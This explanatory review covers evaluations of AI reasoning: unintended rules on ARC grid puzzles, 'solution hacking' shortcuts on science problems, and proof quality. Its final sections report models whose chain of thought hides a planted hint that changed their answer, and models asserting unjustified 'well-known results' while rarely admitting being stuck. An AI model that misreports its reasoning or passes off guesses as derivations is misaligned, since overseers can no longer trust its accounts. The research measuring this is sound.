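Without answer options, a model can't pick the option closest to its own result or rule out the others, but it may still reach the right answer in a way the question's author did not intend. Grid puzzles are useful for studying this because the solver has to produce the whole answer, and researchers can also ask for the rule behind it.

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to infer that rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer counts as correct only if every cell matches. Even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways with ARC's ten colours, so an answer of that size can carry up to about 30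 bits of information, compared with 2.3 for a choice among five options. Blind guessing almost never works, except on the smallest grids.

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, published an easier set of puzzles built around 16 basic ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each idea, each with three test grids, for a total of 480 tasks. They knew that a program might solve one puzzle by a shortcut, but thought it very unlikely that shortcuts would solve most of the puzzles about one idea. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) had already shown why the puzzles should vary. A program that had solved an ARC puzzle about top and bottom solved only 29% of new variations on that idea, and only 8% of variations on a puzzle about boundaries.

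Cognitive scientists would describe this program's success as performance without competence. Performance is what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence is the underlying ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the distinction to Chomsky and cites Firestone's argument that comparisons between people and machines should respect it. Someone can also have the competence and still fail to perform. As *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* points out, a person whose view is blocked has not lost the ability to read.

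### Four rules for one puzzle

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on the 480 tasks: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model had to return a finished grid and state its rule in words. The researchers compared the models' answers with unpublished answers from the people in Moskvichev and colleagues' study.

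The researchers read the rules and gave each one of three labels:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule fits the examples and uses the idea the designers had in mind.
- **Correct-unintended:** the rule fits the examples but uses something else.
- **Incorrect:** the rule fails on at least one example.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and leave the rest. The models received it as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for the colour of each cell. The four solvers' rules were, in paraphrase:

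| Solver | Stated rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Human participant | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the highest and lowest coloured regions and keep those in between | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by number of cells, break ties by the colour's digit, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every object that has the smallest number of cells | Incorrect |

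Gemini's rule fits every example, but only because of which shapes happened to be small and which digits stood for their colours. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. Another puzzle, which codes colours as digits, asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for a row coded 2, 5, 7, but for 5, 2, 7 the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude answered the actual test grid correctly, and the score alone would not distinguish its solution from one that used the middle position.

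### Rules behind the correct grids

The next table shows the rules that solvers gave with their correct grids. The models worked from text and could run Python code, while the people saw pictures. Only each solver's first attempt counts.

| Solver | Tasks with a correct grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
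| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct grids. For o3 and Gemini, a little over 27% of correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. So if the test is meant to measure whether a solver grasps the intended idea, removing the answer options does not eliminate false positives.

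The human figure is the least certain because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to label. Leaving those out raises the human share from 7% to 9%. If all of the missing or unclear rules were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the gap between people and models could be smaller than it looks. Moskvichev and colleagues had also excluded 55 of their 482 recruits for giving empty or nonsensical explanations, which may have made the human rules look better.

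The people also never saw the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people working from rows of numbers might find some of the same shortcuts, though nobody has tested this. They object to others' use of high scores on the text version as evidence that models reason with the abstractions ARC was built to test. The stated rules show that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores.

Based on the published percentages, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule on about 57% of the text tasks, counting both right and wrong grids, although Claude's score was more than 20 points lower. Claude more often stated the intended rule but returned a wrong grid, sometimes only because the format was wrong, while o3 more often got the grid right without stating the intended rule. Ranking them by score would therefore make o3 look much better than Claude at recognising the designers' ideas.

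### The same puzzles as pictures

When the models received the puzzles as images, their scores collapsed, but their rules held up better:

| Model | Correct grid, from images | Intended rule stated, from images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When o3 received the puzzles as text, its score overstated how often it found the intended rule by about 18 percentage points. It solved more puzzles using unintended rules than it got wrong despite finding the intended one. When it received the same puzzles as images, the opposite was true, and its score understated how often it found the intended rule by about 11 points.

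With images, the models seem to struggle mostly with seeing the grid and reproducing it. They often got the grid's dimensions wrong, placed objects slightly off or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. o3 solved only 5.6% of the image tasks without Python, which it could otherwise use to read the grid with image-processing software. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with the drawing of the boat and the drone.

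### How reliable the labels are

People had to judge whether a rule expressed the intended idea, and some cases were close. One researcher labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the whole team discussed disagreements. To test reliability, four team members independently labelled 192 rules. Pairs of labellers agreed on 85% of the rules on average, with a kappa of 0.70. Some individual labels may be wrong, but random disagreement would not easily produce the gap between 27% and 7%.

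The researchers also checked whether the models' grids followed their stated rules. They did in more than 90% of the cases examined, for every model and both kinds of input, and in 98% for o3 working from text. A model could still have found the grid first and then written a rule to fit it.

Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text tasks three times, without Python. Each model's overall rates stayed stable, but its rule received the same label in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the tasks. The results are therefore better evidence of how often a model uses unintended rules than of whether it will use one on a particular puzzle.

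### When an unintended rule works

A rule that fits all the examples and gives the right answer is arguably not a mistake. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes a general version of this argument. It uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. Competence depends on whether the method works on new cases, so a network that learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way.

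Beger and colleagues agree that unintended rules are not incorrect, and some of those they found were nearly as good as the intended ones. In one puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which makes some sense because the shapes on top hide parts of the one below. This rule would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail on a grid where the bottom shape was mostly visible and another shape naturally filled little of its rectangle.

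New grids on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers would show whether a rule carries over. ConceptARC's test grids already do this to some extent, and unintended rules that fit every example often failed on them. According to the published percentages, about 96% of o3's intended rules on the text tasks came with a correct grid, compared with about 55% of its unintended rules. For Gemini, the figures were 95% and 54%. Harder puzzles may lead to both more unintended rules and more mistakes in applying rules, but o3's grids nearly always followed its rules, so such mistakes can't explain much of the gap between o3's two percentages.

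This test can mark a reasonable answer wrong, because the official answer follows the designers' rule and a few examples never determine a single rule. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for such cases among wrong answers to the original ARC puzzles. They took a program that solved each puzzle, had a language model propose small edits to it, and kept the edited programs that reproduced a solver's wrong grid exactly. This worked for about half of the wrong human answers they analysed. In 1.7% of those, the edited program also fitted every example, which made the solver's rule "arguably equally valid". On a smaller set of puzzles, the share for the model Qwen3.5-27B was 6.7%. Such false negatives are uncommon. They also typically found two different programs for the same wrong grid, so even a complete grid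 may not identify the rule behind it.

Changing a puzzle's digits tests the solver's rule without relying on the designers' preferences. If a 3 becomes an 8 throughout a puzzle, the pattern stays the same, but a rule about which digit is larger may give a different answer. Beger and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@". Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. The drop shows that the model's performance depends on the encoding, but not how much of that comes from numerical shortcuts, because symbols may also be harder for a model to process.

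### Writing the rule as a program

Running a rule on hundreds of grids is a stricter test than reading it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five newer models to write their rules for the 400 ARC training puzzles as Python programs. Each program had to work on the original examples and about 300 further grids. In separate sessions, the models also solved the ordinary test grids:

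| Model | Correct test grid | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% |

Four of the five models did worse when they had to give a rule that worked everywhere. Of the failed programs, 84% ran but returned at least one wrong grid, so poor coding was seldom the reason. However, a program could fail because it missed a rare case of the right rule. Developers had probably trained some of these models on the same puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, the gap was wider for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 64% of the test grids but wrote a correct program for only 25% of the puzzles.

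Models that wrote a correct program for a puzzle did not always follow it when answering related questions about that puzzle, such as whether a new pair of grids obeyed the rule. When they answered these questions wrongly, their answers agreed with their programs only 21% of the time. Most of these errors therefore did not come from consistently applying a different rule, and a wrong grid alone is weak evidence that a model has the wrong rule.

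### Ten test grids for each puzzle

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) extends ConceptARC with a program that generates new puzzles. The new set, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 ideas, with three examples and ten test grids per puzzle. With more test grids, an unintended rule is more likely to fail on at least one. The researchers tested eight open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, but none of the leading closed models.

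The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the individual grids. It solved at least one grid on 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23.2%. On the 70% of puzzles where it solved some grids but not all, it could have passed or failed a single-grid test, depending on which grid was used. Only about 36% of its correct grids came from puzzles it solved completely.

These results lie between two extremes. If Qwen3.5-27B either had a fully general rule for a puzzle or could solve none of its grids, it would solve all ten grids on 63.5% of the puzzles. If it had the same independent chance of solving every grid, it would solve all ten on only about 1%. The model was more consistent than chance would predict, but solving one grid did not reliably mean it could solve the next.

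Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain much of the inconsistency. A reviewer found problems in 6.2% of the puzzles. The researchers corrected these, and a second review judged 99.75% of the set valid. But Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models to state their rules, so some of the inconsistency could come from unintended rules that work on certain grids, and some from mistakes in applying the right rule, especially on large grids.

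A further experiment suggests that too many rules often fit three examples. The researchers trained a small model, VARC, from scratch on the examples alone. It solved all ten test grids on 2% of puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and on 58% when given 24. The extra examples would have ruled out many rules that happened to fit the first three. But VARC learns by adjusting its parameters, so a reasoning model that reads the examples in a prompt may not benefit in the same way.

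### How the models represent the puzzles

Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs of the designers' ideas. They recorded a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just after the model read the three examples. They then measured how often two puzzles that shared a feature produced more similar states than two that did not, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

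In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers grouped puzzles mainly by grid layout, while later layers grouped them mainly by the operation involved, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The figure for the operation peaked at 73.4%, compared with 64.5% for ConceptARC's 16 ideas. It was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so visual similarity accounts for little of the grouping by operation.

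This is some evidence that the model forms abstractions that apply across many puzzles, even if they are not the ones the benchmark's designers used to organise the puzzles. The grouping was weakest, at 57.7%, for the way a puzzle selects the objects to change. The four rules for the top-and-bottom puzzle also differed in this way, since all of them removed objects but not the same ones. A model could represent "remove" well and still choose what to remove by size instead of position.

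The measurements are only correlations, and the model may not use these groupings when it solves a puzzle. To test this, Mondorf and colleagues propose altering the model's internal state for one puzzle to resemble its states for puzzles with another operation, then checking whether its answer changes to fit that operation.

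## Correct answers without a derivation on hard science problems

Hard science problems often have short answers, such as a number, a formula or the name of a compound. It is sometimes easier for a model to guess such an answer and check that it fits than to derive it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to maths, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models have since replaced most of the eleven.

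Ren and colleagues use the term solution hacking for a correct answer in which a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem was written to test. They apply three tests:

- **Does the shortcut replace an essential step?** Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- **Does it bypass the skill the problem tests?** An unusual method is fine if experts would accept it as a way of exercising that skill.
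- **Does the reasoning establish the answer?** Showing that a candidate fits some of the conditions is not enough if others might fit too.

They sorted the shortcuts into five types and a remainder:

| Type | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Numerical search | Tries values until one works, where the problem calls for a derivation |
| Enumeration | Goes through possible answers, often stopping at the first that fits |
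| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proving it |
| Formula guessing | Assumes the form of a formula, then fits or checks it |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer and checks only that it fits |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem |

Formula guessing made up 66% of the shortcuts in physics, and answer guessing made up 60% of those in chemistry. These shares are rough, because when an expert and an early version of the AI judge both found a shortcut in the same solution, they agreed on its type only 48% of the time.

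### When a shortcut proves the answer

One problem in the paper asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. The sixth root of that number is about 200,162, so the model looked for primes between 200,130 and 200,200, then multiplied runs of six until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as solution hacking on all three tests. They argue that the model used a local search instead of the intended number theory and showed only that the six primes matched the given product.

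But matching the product settles the answer, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so no other set of primes can have the same product. The model had no other answers to rule out, and its solution passes the third test. The method is valid, even if it may be unintended. Ren and colleagues' own guidelines allow a model to try candidates when that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive.

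The same objection applies to the quadratic equation they use to introduce the idea. A quadratic has at most two roots, so a model that finds two by trial and confirms them exactly has solved it. If the author wanted to test the quadratic formula, the problem should have required it.

Other examples fit the definition better. One problem asks for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model called a formula "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it to 1,038. The formula gave the right answer, but checking three small cases could not rule out a longer tour through 1,038 points.

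In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it matched, but never calculated the percentage for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). In another problem, a model first derived an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the salt, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues accepted the second solution, although both models had tested a candidate.

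The same enumeration can therefore be legitimate or not, depending on its role in the solution, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. That role can be hard to judge when the problem doesn't state which skill it tests. When asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, one model got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola and added a two-line justification. A physicist may cite a known result, but not if the exercise is meant to test whether they can derive it.

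Ren and colleagues do not report how many of the shortcuts they counted were conclusive, like the search for the six primes. Numerical search and enumeration made up about 16% of the shortcuts in maths and less than 6% in the other two subjects, so the objection probably applies to a minority of cases. Still, some of the correct answers they discounted may deserve full credit.

### Scores after removing shortcuts

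Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 served as judges. They read each problem and solution without seeing the official answer, and a solution counted as a shortcut if at least two of them flagged it. No model judged its own solutions, so those counted as shortcuts only if both of the other judges flagged them.

Ren and colleagues then calculated derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts. If *A* is ordinary accuracy and *s* is the share of correct answers that relied on a shortcut, it equals *A*(1 − *s*). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that is 44.0% × (1 − 0.082) = 40.4%. Seven of the eleven results were:

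| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Correct answers flagged | All solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 35.7% |
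| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% | 60.4% |

The judges' discounting of correct answers lowered GPT-4.1's score by 4.4 percentage points and Gemini's by 3.6. GPT-4.1 had far fewer correct answers, so the discounted ones made up 44% of its total, compared with only 8% of Gemini's. Among all eleven models, GPT-5.5 had the highest score before the adjustment but fell to third after it. Kimi K3 moved up to first, and Gemini rose from fifth to second.

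Part of Gemini's advantage may come from the voting rule. Gemini's solutions had two judges, who both had to agree to flag one, whereas GPT-4.1's had three, and any two were enough. A third judge could only have increased the number of Gemini solutions flagged.

Ren and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the share of correct answers reached by shortcuts grows steeply as models get weaker. The two weakest models have the highest shares, but the trend is not clear among the rest. GPT-5.2's score was less than half of GPT-5.5's, yet the judges discounted 19% of its correct answers, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5.

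The last column includes wrong answers, even though the definition of solution hacking requires a correct one. For every 100 solutions by GPT-4.1, the judges flagged about 60, of which only four or five had the right answer. The flags on the rest show that the model guessed or asserted something, but doing so did not raise its score. The third numerical column estimates false positives among the answers that earned credit.

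### Harder problems and newer versions

The overall flag rate rose from 2.2% on easy textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this rise is because only the stronger models were tested on the easy problems. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. These rates also include wrong answers, which are more common on harder problems.

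Difficulty was not the only influence on the flag rate. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, was among the hardest but had a flag rate of only 16%, compared with 42% for the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because PHYBench's answers are symbolic formulas, which are harder to guess and check than a whole number or the name of a compound. They did not test this by asking for the same answer in different forms.

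They also followed three model families through successive versions, using one outside judge for each family:

| Family | Versions | Solutions flagged, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

The judges differed in strictness, so the rates can't be compared directly across model families. Within each family, the rate fell with every new version until Claude Opus 4.8, when it rose. Opus 4.8 also scored lower than its predecessor. The increase in the rate did little to inflate its score. In the main results, shortcuts accounted for 8.9 points of Opus 4.7's accuracy and 8.0 points of Opus 4.8's. The additional flags were on wrong answers, which rose from about 12% of all solutions to 30%.

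### Whether the judges undercount

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the judges missed shortcuts more often than they wrongly flagged clean solutions. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert to each, and the comparison with the judges covers 293 of them. The judges missed 40 of the 103 solutions that experts labelled as shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean ones.

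Whether such errors make a rate too low depends on how common shortcuts are. If *r* is the true share, the judges will report:

reported share = (63/103) × *r* + (32/190) × (1 − *r*)

| True share of shortcuts | Share the judges would report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 39% |

At these error rates, the judges undercount shortcuts when the true share is above about 30% and overcount them when it is below. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions they labelled, so the judges' misses slightly outnumbered their false alarms there. For nine of the eleven models, the judges flagged less than a quarter of the correct answers. At the same error rates, a reported share of 25% would mean a true share of about 18%.

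The error rates may not hold for the full set of solutions. Ren and colleagues included many solutions that an earlier AI judge had flagged, so that the experts would see enough shortcuts. A clean solution that one judge wrongly flagged is more likely to be wrongly flagged by others, so this choice probably raised the false-alarm rate. It probably also made misses look rarer, since it favoured shortcuts that an AI judge could spot.

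The judges flagged only 12.3% of Kimi K3's solutions, fewer than false alarms alone would produce at the sample's rate of 17%. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, so the false-alarm rate there cannot have been much higher than that. If the false-alarm rate were 2% and the miss rate matched the sample's, the judges would undercount shortcuts whenever the true share exceeded about 5%. Clean solutions to hard problems are probably easier to mistake for shortcuts, which would put that threshold between 5% and 30%.

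Ren and colleagues corrected for the selection when they assessed the earlier judge. The correction raised the estimated share of shortcuts for the three models in the experts' sample from 31% to 37% in maths, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The overall flag rates are therefore probably too low, at least by the experts' standard. But the correction covers right and wrong answers together and does not apply to the final three-judge panel, so it cannot show that derivation-adjusted accuracy is too high for every model.

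The judges missed some errors because they accepted false claims without checking them. In one solution, a model wrote that it had tested a number exhaustively and found it prime. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1,867. The judges agreed with the experts on 75% of solutions, but a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on 65%. Their verdict on any one solution is therefore weak evidence, though averages over hundreds of solutions are more useful.

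### Telling models not to guess

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models could derive their answers when told not to take shortcuts. They gave 336 competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems to the three models that had served as judges, for a total of 1,008 solutions per prompt. Four new prompts discouraged guessing in different ways and let a model say that it could not solve the problem rigorously:

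| Prompt | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is necessary | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Explain the grading rule, allow justified enumeration | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Commit to a method, then mark each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

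With the last and strictest prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy by 3.4. Ren and colleagues infer that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts and that the models could not replace them with derivations. The results with the list of forbidden shortcuts support this better, because accuracy fell by 3.2 points while derivation-adjusted accuracy stayed almost the same.

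The strictest prompt also removed many clean answers. Claude Opus 4.7's derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's barely changed, from 43.2% to 42.6%. The paper reports two different drops in derivation-adjusted accuracy for this prompt in maths, 6.0 points in the introduction and 1.2 in the appendix.

A model that abstained may still have been able to derive the answer. It may have rejected a sound solution, or stopped trying sooner because the prompt allowed it to. On competition maths, where the problems were easier for the models, requiring a proof that the answer was necessary raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. Models had apparently been using shortcuts on some problems where they could produce a derivation. The prompts also used the same expert labels as the judges' instructions, so they may have taught models how to write solutions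 the judges would accept.

### Grading the whole proof

A solution can avoid shortcuts and still contain mistakes. When Ren and colleagues ran a separate check for faulty steps, it flagged 53% of 117 solutions that had correct answers and no shortcuts. The checker may have been too strict, but derivation-adjusted accuracy does not require every step to be right, whereas a mathematician grading a proof does.

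*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) compares proofs with final answers on research-level maths. Each of its 77 problems asks for a proof, and many also have follow-up questions with definite answers. The mathematician who wrote the problem grades the proof from 0 to 3, and a program marks the follow-ups. In results added in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-ups but gave complete proofs for an estimated 49% of the problems.

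One problem requires a closed formula that counts certain graphs for every value of a number *g*, and its follow-up questions require the counts when *g* is 3, 8 and 10,000. A model that finds only a long sum can still answer all three follow-ups correctly by evaluating the sum on a computer, even though it hasn't found the closed formula.

The 26-point difference is not a false-positive rate, because the follow-ups covered 40 problems while the proof results covered 62, with a statistical model filling in missing grades. Different graders gave the same proof the same score only 56% of the time, although 90% of their scores were within one point of each other. On problems that had both, follow-up scores and proof grades correlated at 0.51, so final answers were a useful but incomplete guide to the quality of the proofs.

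Schmitt and colleagues found that the proofs often failed because a model added one unjustified assumption or false claim that made the problem much easier, sometimes calling it a "well-known result". Different models occasionally made the same mistake, so agreement between models did not guarantee that a proof was correct. The models almost never reported that they were stuck.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) offers a closer comparison because its human judges graded proofs that came with correct final answers to the same competition problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer scores, but the quality of their proofs varied widely. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time, so inconsistent grading is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

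Models have since become much better at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports strong results in difficult proof competitions, while GPT-5.5 reached 97% on two contests that ask only for final answers. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 a year earlier (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

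AI has also proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes an OpenAI model's proof about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published it with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it.

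These achievements do not show how often a model derives its answer to a hard question when someone asks only for the result. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. Lean would have rejected the proof if a guess had replaced a necessary step. But Torres points out that the checks do not explain the proof, and Alpöge released no version written for people to read.

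## Whether a written explanation shows how the answer was reached

A computer can check a proof in Lean without any information about how its author found it. But researchers usually read explanations of exam answers to learn how a student or model reached them, which assumes that the explanation describes the reasoning. People and models can instead choose an answer first and find reasons for it afterwards, or leave out what led them to it.

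### Students who can explain answers they reject

Weinlader, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *A new approach for uncovering student resources with multiple-choice questions*, interviewed 16 university students who had taken or were taking physics. For each question, the students rated how likely each option was to be correct. They then gave the most convincing explanation they could for every option, including those they didn't believe, and rated the options again.

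In both questions, a battleship fires two shells at the same moment, and students decide which of two targets gets hit first, or whether the shells land together. A shell's time in the air depends only on the height *h* of its highest point and the acceleration due to gravity, *g*:

T = 2√(2h/g)

A shell that climbs twice as high stays in the air about 1.4 times as long, however far away it lands. In the first question, shell 2 has the lower peak and lands first. In the second, the peaks are equal and the shells land at the same time.

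| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular wrong answer | They land together | Target 1 is hit first |
| Students who rated it most likely, including ties | 13 | 11 |
| Of these, students who gave a valid explanation for the correct answer | 11 | 3 |

The 11 include four students who mentioned only that shell 2 takes a more direct path. Weinlader and colleagues accepted this because a lower launch angle means less time in the air when the starting speeds are equal. On a stricter count, 7 of the 13 gave the lower peak as a reason. Even so, a teacher who saw only these students' choices might have taught them an idea they could already put into words, when their difficulty was in preferring it to the alternatives.

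The students could explain wrong answers just as readily. On the first question, 14 of them explained that target 1 would be hit first because it was closer, but none of the 14 thought this was the most likely answer, and on average they gave it an 18% chance. Weinlader and colleagues call such cases "false difficulties", because a teacher could mistake the explanation for what the student believes.

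The proportions are rough because they come from 16 students and two questions. The results show that a student can produce a sensible explanation without having used it to choose an answer, but not that students would misreport their own reasons, since these students were inventing reasons that somebody else might have.

### People asked for their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain themselves often have no access to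 the real cause and offer one that seems plausible.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. People who think aloud while working can report what they are attending to, but people asked afterwards why they did something may have to infer a cause they never noticed, as the shoppers did. The think-aloud interviews that Singh and Rosengrant used are therefore better evidence than a reason written after the choice. Neither kind of report will include an influence the student was unaware of.

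A chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the final answer. Researchers have to test separately whether it is as informative as thinking aloud.

### Planting a hint

The stockings were identical, so Nisbett and Wilson knew that their quality could not explain the shoppers' preference. Researchers can create a similar situation for a language model by adding a hint to a question, and they can also ask the same model the same question without it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 300 questions from MMLU and the 198 in GPQA Diamond:

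1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. If the model switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Young traces the method to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who found that suggested answers and patterns in the position of correct options could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

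Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Five kinds added text to the question, and these changed an answer in 10,276 cases. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint also mattered:

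| What the hint contained | Answers switched | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The letter an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young suggests that training encourages models to point out rule-breaking but not to admit deferring to someone. The experiment did not test this.

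Some of the switches would probably have happened without the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, but the sixth kind of hint gives some idea of how many answers might change by themselves. It only moved the target option to position A, and models then switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 attempts. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also unrelated to the hint, and none of those chains of thought acknowledged it, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would matter much less in the other rows.

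### The DeepSeek-R1 figures

Young could not reproduce the earlier result for DeepSeek-R1. The judge found an acknowledgement in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported. *Lie to Me* places 74.8% within their range in one passage, but the two figures they reported were 25% and 39%.

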